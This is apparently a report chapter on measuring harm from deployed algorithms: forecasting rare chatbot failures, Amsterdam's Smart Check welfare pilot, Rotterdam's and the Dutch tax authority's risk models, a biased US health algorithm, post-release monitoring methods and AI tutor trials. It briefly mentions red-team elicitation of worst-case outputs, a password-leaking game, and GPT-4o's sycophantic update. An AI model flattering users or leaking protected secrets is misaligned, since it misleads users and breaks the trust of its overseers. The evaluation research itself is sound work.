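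The fit is also sensitive to chance because it uses only ten points. In the worked example, if the worst of the 1,000 test queries had a probability of 5.0% instead of 6.6%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 37% to 26%. Using more points would reduce this noise, but the added queries would be less extreme and might not follow the same line. The method also gives no margin of error, and Jones and colleagues list adding one among the improvements still to be made.

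Their longest forecasts covered roughly a thousandfold increase in queries, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They expect the method to extend to such scales because the line on a logarithmic plot has to go only a little further, but this seems too optimistic. Each tenfold increase brings in kinds of prompt that were too rare to matter before, and nobody can check the forecast in advance by running a billion queries. The same caution applies to using the method to forecast failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages, the rate OpenAI considers the limit of deployment simulation.

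Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a set of prompts into a small test and a large mock deployment, and train the model to reduce the error of the forecast from one to the other. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic prompts, a version of the training that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of about three. An earlier attempt on those prompts improved the forecasts but left the models unable to give usable replies. The researchers therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in the training.

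A developer can also keep forecasting after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using it to predict how much longer the system can run at low risk. In a staged release, the developer could fit a new line before each increase in users, using the prompts people had sent, including any tricks they had recently learned, and delay the increase if the forecast risk was too high.

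## What testing revealed in welfare and health systems

Systems that select people for investigation or extra care make mistakes every week, whereas a chatbot's worst failures are rare. Testers can easily find the selection systems' mistakes, but it is harder to establish whom they affect and whether they will affect the same people when the system is used on new cases. Amsterdam made an unusual effort to find out before it let software screen welfare applicants.

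### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may pass the application to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. In more than half of these investigations, they find nothing wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city began designing Smart Check in 2019, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted it to flag fewer people and find a larger share of the faulty applications. They predicted it would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

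The model scored each application on 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can reveal ethnicity. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that mostly adds up a separate contribution from each data point, so staff could see what had raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 were flagged for investigation, but the model could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check the flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide.

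The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which staff had labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, audited the model with the city's cooperation, and the city admitted to the newsroom that these labels were partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

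A difference of that size can make a model's flags much less reliable. Suppose a model flags 70% of faulty applications and 30% of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 applications are faulty, it flags 350 faulty and 150 sound ones, so 30% of its flags are wrong. If only 70 of the 1,000 are faulty, it flags 49 faulty and 279 sound ones, so 85% of its flags are wrong.

The consultancy Deloitte, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the city's data protection officer all approved the project. But the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, advised the city in March 2022 to stop, arguing that the experiment affected fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the developers used this advice to remove variables that might discriminate, such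 as year of birth. They carried on, however, and the elected city council heard about the project only in March 2023, when the pilot was about to begin.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting the model's treatment of migrants overall could still leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, worse off. He also doubted that it was acceptable for a city to use data about past behaviour to predict what its citizens will do. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument against predictive optimization.

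### Choosing a measure of fairness

The same model can look fair or unfair depending on how a tester counts its errors. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's original model.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the group's flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
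| False positive rate | Share of people with sound applications whom the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Three of the measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the false discovery rate suggests one against Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, which is

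wrongly flagged members of the group ÷ all members of the group

because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure also has a practical advantage. Staff need to recheck only the applications that the model flags, whereas the false positive rate requires them to know how many of the others were sound.

The city's measure is weak because it ignores how many people in each group could be wrongly flagged. The percentages above imply that about 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in this data needed investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, the groups would have been equal by the city's measure, but the model would have flagged 35% of the non-Dutch people with sound applications and 26% of the Dutch ones. As in the earlier example of the two towns, the measures conflict because the groups differ in how often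 they need investigating.

### The correction and the live pilot

In May 2022 the city ran its first model on applications from the previous year. Experts rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then tested its own caseworkers the same way, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

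The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. In the standard version of this method, the weight of each case is

share of such cases expected if group and label were unrelated ÷ their actual share

Suppose 100 past cases involve 40 non-Western and 60 Western applicants, and staff judged 28 of the non-Western cases and 30 of the Western ones worth investigating. That is 58% of all cases, so the expected number of non-Western cases worth investigating would be 23.2 if nationality made no difference. Each of the 28 gets a weight of 23.2 ÷ 28, or 0.83. The expected number not worth investigating is 16.8, so each of the other 12 non-Western cases gets a weight of 16.8 ÷ 12, or 1.4. After Western cases are weighted the same way, the share worth investigating is 58% in both groups.

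*AI Fairness 360* (2018), a paper on a software toolkit for reducing bias, describes a data set in which women are about 20 percentage points less likely than men to have a high income. Reweighting the data brings that gap close to zero. But the method guarantees equality only in the labels of the training data, so a developer still has to test whether it equalises the finished model's errors between women and men.

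In Amsterdam's test, the false positive shares of applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities became almost the same, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the difference in false discovery rates grew, and so did the difference in false positive rates between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked. Lighthouse goes slightly too far in considering such trade-offs unavoidable, because a more accurate model can improve several measures at once.

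The city then tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse found that the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations, and its flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers' had been.

According to the account on openresearch.amsterdam, by contrast, the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse gives a more detailed account and has published its data, so its view of the model's performance seems more credible. But the comparison with caseworkers is weak in either account. Lighthouse reports that the model replaced their screening entirely during the pilot, which left no caseworker decisions on the same applications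 to compare with the model's, although the Pulitzer Center says a person also reviewed each application.

"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the bias results. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women. If the true rates were equal, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, the city would have needed roughly 2,000 applicants of each sex.

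### How a correction can fail on new applicants

Lighthouse thinks the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low for real applicants. That would explain the extra investigations but not why the bias reversed. Nobody has established what caused the reversal. Possible causes include chance and differences between the new applicants and those in the test.

In the invented example below, the original model wrongly flags 10% of applicants with savings and 20% of those with several addresses. Reweighting swaps these rates. Neither model wrongly flags anyone else. Each column describes 1,000 people.

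| | Group A, test | Group B, test | Group A, new | Group B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have savings | 300 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Have several addresses | 200 | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Have neither | 500 | 300 | 300 | 500 |
| Wrongly flagged by original model | 70 | 130 | 90 | 90 |
| Wrongly flagged by reweighted model | 80 | 80 | 120 | 60 |

In the test, the original model wrongly flags almost twice as many people in group B as in group A, and reweighting removes the difference. Then more members of group A apply with savings, and fewer members of group B apply with several addresses. The reweighted model wrongly flags twice as many people in group A as in group B after this change, although it handles each kind of application as before. The original model would have wrongly flagged both groups equally.

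A city can partly guard against this by testing the corrected model on several past years of applications. If the gap varies from year to year, equality in any one test means little. But these tests can't reveal future changes in the applicants.

Staff wanted about 12 more months to improve Smart Check. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use. In the entry, last changed in September 2025, the city still claims that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost every sensitive characteristic.

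### Rotterdam and the childcare benefits scandal

Rotterdam used a welfare risk score from 2017 to 2021 with far less testing. The consultancy Accenture helped the city build a model that ranked about 30,000 recipients on 315 variables, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. For *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues obtained the model and ran altered copies of real records through it. When they changed every record to show poor Dutch, 2.2 times as many people counted as high-risk as when every record showed good Dutch. They had no data on who had broken the rules, so they couldn't say how many flags were wrong. But the city could have learned a good deal from simple checks before using the model. The model's code included a script to check whether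 it selected too many people of a particular gender, age or district, but nobody used it. The city could also have counted the people under 27 in the training data. There were only 52, where a representative sample would have had about 880, and age was the model's most important variable. The Pulitzer Center reported that the city paused the model after government-backed auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results.

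The Dutch tax authority's model for childcare benefits contributed to much greater harm. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that the authority adopted it in 2013 to score applications on several dozen risk factors, including "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". The authority stopped payments to parents with high scores and sent their applications to officials, who could not see why the model had flagged them. It had not assessed the risks to human rights beforehand. Scoring each past application twice, once as Dutch and once as non-Dutch, would have shown how much citizenship affected the score. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, and the government resigned in 2021. But no test of the model would have revealed most of the damage, because the benefit rules caused it. A missing signature could cost a family all the benefits it had received.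 When parents they had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, officials assumed intent or gross negligence and refused repayment in instalments. A model with equal error rates would have exposed Dutch and non-Dutch families more equally to these harsh rules. Amnesty describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

Redress is still incomplete. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (September 2026) reported that a foundation dealing with claims for extra compensation was completing about 300 a month, but it needs to complete at least 675 a month for the government to meet its target for the end of 2027. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions from Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), says that a court in The Hague has also held the state liable for harm to the children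 of an affected parent.

Officials might have noticed some of these problems just by reading the list of inputs. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that Rotterdam could have foreseen its model's bias by comparing the variables with the history of Dutch welfare policy, which had long treated single and migrant mothers with suspicion. The variables included a mother's age when she had her first child and the number of her past relationships. This check takes little effort, and officials can do it before they have a working model. But it can't show how much each variable matters. On a scale of importance where age scored 100, the mother's age at first birth scored 11 and the number of past unmarried partners scored 0.45. Officials would also have found less to object to in Smart Check, whose developers had already removed the most suspicious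 inputs.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

The American medical algorithm mentioned earlier, which estimated patients' needs from the cost of their care, shows that a model can predict its target accurately and still be unfair. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). Hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

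The algorithm used a year of insurance records, excluding race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Black and white patients with the same score had about the same care costs. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions, an average of 4.8 against 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, in part because Black patients had poorer access to it.

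Suppose a Black patient and a white patient each have five chronic conditions, and their care will cost $10,200 and $12,000. An algorithm that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the Black patient as less in need. For patients with the same score, the study found roughly

average cost (Black) = average cost (white)

average illness (Black) > average illness (white)

An accuracy test on cost checks only the first line, even if the tester reports results separately by race. Predicting cost more accurately would not remove the gap in the second line, because the gap in spending is real. To find the fault, a tester has to compare the scores with a measure closer to the programme's purpose. The researchers did this with past records, so the developer could probably have done it before selling the product.

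The researchers then simulated a selection based more closely on health, replacing healthier white patients around the automatic cut-off with sicker Black patients until Black and white patients near it were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation served only as a benchmark. The researchers also trained new models, and Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Predicting chronic conditions is still imperfect, because people who rarely see a doctor will have fewer recorded diagnoses.

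The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias: Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Working with the researchers, it combined predictions of cost and health, which reduced this gap by 84%. In October 2019 New York's health and insurance regulators told UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to either show that the algorithm didn't discriminate or stop using it. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule that requires hospitals and other organisations receiving federal health funds to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age and similar traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. Checking the inputs for race would not have flagged this algorithm, because race wasn't one of them.

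Amsterdam had a milder version of the same problem. Smart Check learned to predict whether staff would consider an application worth investigating, and in the tests, city experts also decided whether each flag was correct. If staff judged one group more harshly, the tests would have counted some wrongful flags as correct. De Zwart has asked why the city doesn't instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

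### Whether Amsterdam's assessment worked

Amsterdam stopped its system after about 1,600 applications, while Rotterdam used its model for around four years and the tax authority used its own for longer. Amsterdam spent less than a quarter of what it had hoped to save in a single year. People who favour assessment see this as a success, because the city set conditions in advance and gave up the system when it couldn't show that the system met them.

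Tests on past applications found a serious bias in Amsterdam's model, but they made the correction look more dependable than it was. The corrected model had equal error rates in these tests, and de Koning took that as a reason to continue. The corrected model's problems appeared only in the pilot, when needless investigations could affect real applicants. The Amsterdam case is therefore better evidence for a small, closely watched release than for relying on tests with past data.

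De Zwart draws the opposite lesson, that the city applied every tool recommended for responsible AI to "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* links this disagreement to a deeper one over whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights. Amnesty thinks risk profiling by governments is incompatible with them and wants it banned, Van Trigt (2026) reported in *Amnesty International* in June.

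One failed pilot is weak evidence that no such system could be fair. Smart Check had a small training set, subjective labels and a poorly chosen threshold, and a better model might have avoided some of its errors. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes that there is still little evidence about how public-sector systems behave in the organisations that use them. But the critics' case doesn't depend on the pilot. Two months before the first bias results, the Participation Council advised the city to stop. Its objection that the screening was disproportionate would apply even if the model had treated every group equally.

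The screening was still unfair after the city stopped the model and went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that caseworkers wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, is uneasy about this, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the existing process discriminates, but she would rather the city address the cost of living and its own distrust of claimants.

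The city asked for certainty that a model does not discriminate, which no trial can provide. It could instead have decided in advance how large a gap between groups it would tolerate, assigned applications at random to the model or to caseworkers, and had experts recheck both sets without knowing which process had flagged them. With enough applications, this would have shown which process wrongly flagged more people and which groups each one burdened most. It would not have settled whether the city should investigate so many applicants.

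## Measuring harm to a population once a system is in use

Experts rechecked Smart Check's flags, which is how Amsterdam learned that the system was still making unequal mistakes. Few organisations do this once a system is running, and no chatbot company could follow up hundreds of millions of users one by one. But staged release and legal responsibility both depend on somebody noticing unforeseen harm, including harm spread so thinly that no single case looks unusual.

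### Six ways to look for harm

The main methods differ in how good a comparison they offer and how much help they need from the organisation that runs the system.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | People who notice a harm, connect it with the system and report it | Misses slow or private harm |
| Usage logs | Access to the operator's records | Leave out non-users, and don't show what happened to users afterwards |
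| Surveys | A representative sample that includes non-users | Too small for rare harms, and people misjudge their own use |
| Comparison before and after | Outcome records from both periods, and ideally a similar group that never got the system | Other things change at the same time |
| Random holdout group | An operator willing to withhold the system from people chosen at random | Those people may use a rival system instead |
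| Rollout in random order | Many regions, schools or offices, and control over when each one starts | The comparison ends once everyone has the system |

Usage logs are especially easy to misread. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths practice website with an AI tutor, available to about 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. A gain of that size would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But keen students practise more and might have done better anyway, so the logs can't show that the tutor helped.

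A comparison before and after a release has to allow for everything else that changed. Suppose wrongful refusals rise from 5% to 6% of claims in welfare offices that adopt new software, and from 5% to 5.4% in offices that keep their clerks. The estimated effect of the software is the difference between the two changes,

(6 − 5) − (5.4 − 5) = 0.6 percentage points

which is right only if the two groups of offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Developments Today's *Large grade dataset points to AI-driven inflation in unsupervised coursework* reports a study that tracked 319 university courses from 2018 to 2025. The researcher used syllabi from before ChatGPT to identify the courses that relied most on writing and coding assignments. In those courses the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, and the biggest jump was in unsupervised work. The likeliest explanation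 is that AI was doing some of the work, so the higher grades don't show that students learned more.

With a random holdout, users and non-users initially differ only by chance. Suppose a chatbot raises the yearly rate of hospital admissions for psychosis from 10 to 12 per 10,000 people. By the formula given earlier for A/B tests, a trial would need about 431,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase. If half of the people in the holdout used a similar chatbot from another company, the difference between the groups would halve, and the trial would need about 1.8 million people in each group.

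Releasing a system in random order avoids permanently withholding it from anyone. If the operator randomises whole regions, the comparison can also include effects on people who don't use the system. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this design to university classes in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would start using them at once and which a term later. In the trial of about 7,200 students, the tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59).

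The number of groups limits such a trial more than the number of people does, because students who share a teacher tend to get similar results. If each group has *m* people, and a share *ρ* of the variation in outcomes lies between groups, the trial is about as informative as one that individually assigned

total number of people ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

people. For 2,400 students in 30 classes of 80, with *ρ* = 0.1, that is only about 270.

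### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

reports = exposure × harm per use × share of harms that someone reports

The number of reported harms can rise even as each use of a system becomes safer. If use triples, harm per use falls by 45%, and press attention doubles the share of harms that people report, the number of reports rises by a factor of 3.3.

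*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating harm and exposure separately. The analyst first sets a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. In the main example, the question is how many conversations there were in which US users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

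Public databases of news reports were little help to the researchers. In the OECD's database, matching entries rose from eight in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about chatbots, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They therefore combined OpenAI's figures on distressed users with estimates of how many Americans used chatbots.

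| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating" because exposure is growing while harm per use falls. They would call it "escalating" if harm per use were rising too. A system is "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per use rises, and "receding" if neither is getting worse. They warn that total harm from a "mitigating" system can still grow, as it did in this example, where there were 1.6 million more bad conversations in the second year.

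The totals are probably far too high. The 60% figure for 2024 comes from OpenAI's deliberately difficult test conversations, not from ordinary use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning, and the researchers applied that rate to every company and both years, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. The trend may be more reliable than the totals, because an error shared by both years cancels out when one year is divided by the other. After allowing for rough uncertainty in the inputs, the researchers put the chance that the trend is mitigating at 59%, with a 10% chance that it is escalating and a 32% chance that the data are insufficient to tell. Yearly totals also hide short episodes, such as the four days of GPT-4o's sycophantic update.

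Reporting laws do little to improve the data. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had laws requiring reports of AI incidents, and New York's takes effect in 2027. The two state laws apply to a handful of leading developers, cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and don't require public disclosure. EU authorities don't have to combine or publish the reports they receive.

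### When most alarms are false

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania relies on software that flags conversations. Such a small share is hard to measure even with very good software. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.07%, and the software catches 90% of affected users (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 99.9% of everyone else (its *specificity*).

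| Per million users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Not affected | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

The software flags 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share, and only 39% of the flags are correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

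A researcher who knows the error rates can correct the estimate:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the figures above, this gives (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.07%. But a small error in the specificity changes the estimate a lot. With the same number of flags, the estimated prevalence would be about 0.126% if specificity were 99.95%, and about 0.014% if it were 99.85%.

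If clinicians reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users, they would find that about 39% of the flags were right, give or take three percentage points. Finding out how many people the software misses is much harder, because only about one in 14,000 unflagged users is affected. Clinicians also disagree with one another. When OpenAI's experts judged models' replies in mental health conversations, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

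More accurate detection software can also make users' health appear to improve. Raising specificity from 99.9% to 99.95% would cut the share of users flagged from 0.163% to 0.113%, a fall of 31%, even if no one's health had changed. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. To get a reliable trend, a company could run the old software alongside the new for a while.

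False alarms matter even more if the company acts on individual flags, for example by contacting someone's family. If the errors were independent from week to week, the software would wrongly flag about 5% of unaffected users at least once a year. The real share is probably lower, because the software is likely to wrongly flag the same people repeatedly.

### Measuring AI use like diet

Even perfect software for analyzing company logs would cover only people who use the product. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, April 2026) compares studying AI's health effects from these logs to studying smoking with data only on people who buy cigarettes. It likens short experiments to studying diet through a single meal in a laboratory. The paper proposes that health studies routinely measure people's use of AI, as they already do with diet and exercise.

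Measuring AI use takes more than asking people whether they use it. Parikh and colleagues would record which tools people have access to and use, how often and for how long, for what purpose, and how much they depend on them. They analyse a US survey of 1,163 adults, in which 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Use for health differed by group, at 30% of Black adults, 16% of white adults and 9% of Hispanic adults. Although these subgroups are small, the figures suggest that any effects of AI health advice, good or bad, would affect Black adults first.

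Some researchers call a person's own use of AI *personal exposure*. *Ambient exposure* affects people whether or not they use AI, as when an insurer uses AI to decide their claims or someone close to them follows a chatbot's advice. A study that treats all non-users as unexposed may underestimate a harm that affects both users and non-users.

Parikh and colleagues give the example of a study of depression in teenagers aged 13 to 17 who have no previous diagnosis. Researchers would measure the teenagers' chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and phone records, and count new episodes of depression. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. But teenagers who are becoming depressed may turn to chatbots for support, which could make chatbots look harmful even if they had no effect. Researchers can adjust for this only if they have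 measured the early signs of depression. Parikh and colleagues therefore also recommend studying sudden changes that users didn't choose, such as a company tightening its safety filters or a government passing a new rule.

General surveys would still miss rare harms. A sample of 1,163 people would include, on average, fewer than one person with a condition that affects 0.07% of the population. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health outcomes.

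They would also like registries of AI exposure modeled on the systems that monitor drugs after approval. Drug monitoring is a good model in some ways. Drug trials, like small A/B tests, often miss rare harms, so regulators keep looking after a drug goes on sale. Regulators have to compare reported cases with the number of people who took the drug and with how often the illness occurs anyway, and an investigator of chatbots would have to make the same kind of comparison.

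The comparison with drugs is weaker for measuring dose. Every tablet of a drug contains the same substance and a prescription records who received how much, but a chatbot adapts to each user, and its developer may replace the model halfway through a study. A drug's approved purpose also gives regulators a benefit to weigh against side effects, while people use chatbots for almost anything. Parikh and colleagues also stress that AI companies control the data needed to study their own products, whereas mandatory reporting gives drug researchers independent access. A government could remove this last difference by law. Parikh's team wants companies to be required to share data, with privacy safeguards, and to submit to independent audits.

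### When a system changes the data used to judge it

A prediction is *performative* if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. Suppose a hospital's model picks out 100 patients and correctly predicts that 40 of them will need emergency care. Nurses visit all 100 and prevent half of the emergencies. The records show 20 emergencies where the model predicted 40, so the model appears to overestimate risk. If the developer retrains it on these records, similar patients will get lower scores and may lose the visits that were keeping them well.

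Performative prediction can also make a bad model look good. Suppose 5% of welfare claims are faulty in each of two districts, but a model selects 900 claims for investigation in the first district and 100 in the second. Investigators find 45 faulty claims in the first and five in the second, which seems to confirm that the first district is much worse, although the rate is 5% in both. Comparing rates can still mislead if the model also chooses which claims to investigate within each district, so the agency should also investigate a small random sample of all claims.

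A programme's success can similarly distort its evaluation. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied an AI tutor in remedial maths classes in Tennessee. Students left these classes once they had caught up, and by the last term 40% of those in the study had gone. If the tutor worked, comparing only the students who remained would have left out many of those it had helped most, so Oreopoulos and Low kept students in the analysis after they left. Keeping them made almost no difference to the overall estimate in this trial, but the bias from excluding them would be larger for a more effective programme.

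### Three trials of AI tutors

The Tennessee study is one of three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, that measured students' results and reached very different conclusions.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tutor | Guided Learning in Google's Gemini | Khanmigo, with the practice website Khan Academy | A study assistant built on GPT-4o |
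| Students | 1,763 in 12 junior secondary schools | Low-performing students in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| What the researchers randomised | 48 classrooms | Year groups within each school | 30 instructors |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
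| Use | 69% of students reached the requested 12 hours | The median student messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 in maths | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in maths | −0.37 in final grades |

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of lessons in which the teacher set the goal, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed the material. The gain in test scores would move an average student from the 50th to about the 60th percentile, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Students who were already strong at maths gained most. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and scored the tests. The comparison classes kept their ordinary lessons, so the trial can't separate Gemini's effect from that of the rest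 of the lesson format.

In Tennessee, the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Nearly all the students whose messages Oreopoulos and Low could examine tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, but students didn't message it noticeably more. Chalkbeat quotes Oreopoulos as saying that the tutor is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". The trial can't show whether the tutor contributed anything, because students got it together with a new practice programme.

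The Maryland result is harder to interpret. Barshay reports that the university's provost asked for the trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, found that grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant where they could compare sections of the same course. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 and less certain. Recorded participation on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations in the same-course comparison. Some of that drop would be harmless, because students who ask the assistant when homework is due have less reason to open the course page, but the measure also covered quizzes, discussions and submitted assignments.

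Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, objects that too few students used the assistant for it to have had such a large effect. If it affected only the 15% who used it, an average loss of 0.29 standard deviations would mean that each of them lost about 1.9 (0.29 ÷ 0.15). That would move an average student down to about the 3rd percentile, which is hard to believe. The assistant may have changed how instructors taught or how other students worked, or the two groups may have differed by chance, which can easily happen with only 30 instructors. Bartanen also notes that only two instructors finished the term with the assistant set to guide students towards answers instead of giving them. The trial justified delaying the wider release, but it is weak evidence that AI tutoring itself harms learning.

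Testing the models alone could not have predicted these differences. For any tutor,

average effect = (share who use it × effect on users) + (share who don't × effect on non-users)

and a test of the model's replies provides evidence about only the effect on users. Gemini's Guided Learning and Khanmigo both asked guiding questions and rarely or never gave answers away, so such a test might have rated them about equally. Even tests with real students can miss the problem. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and found equal gains from AI and human tutors on the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools. But it gave students a tutoring session, whereas the difficulty in Tennessee was getting them to ask for help.

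Measures of engagement and satisfaction can't replace measures of learning either. In Li and colleagues' trial, exam scores rose, but recorded engagement and course ratings did not change detectably. A university that relied on those two measures would have concluded that the tools had no effect. In a separate survey, which 41% of students answered, 16 times as many thought the AI tools had improved their experience as thought they had worsened it.

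### What governments measure, and who holds the data

Governments mostly count how many AI systems they have. US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Sidhu and Merluzzi's *Governments Are Counting AI Tools. They Should Be Measuring Public Value* (2026), written for Georgetown University's Beeck Center. Agencies use many of these systems to look for fraud or choose whom to audit. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, for example, uses about 250 models to help review four to five million claims a day. The amount of fraud such models catch doesn't show how many honest claims they delay or block. Sidhu and Merluzzi want state and local governments to measure wrongful denials, waiting times, speed of approval, and the burden on applicants.

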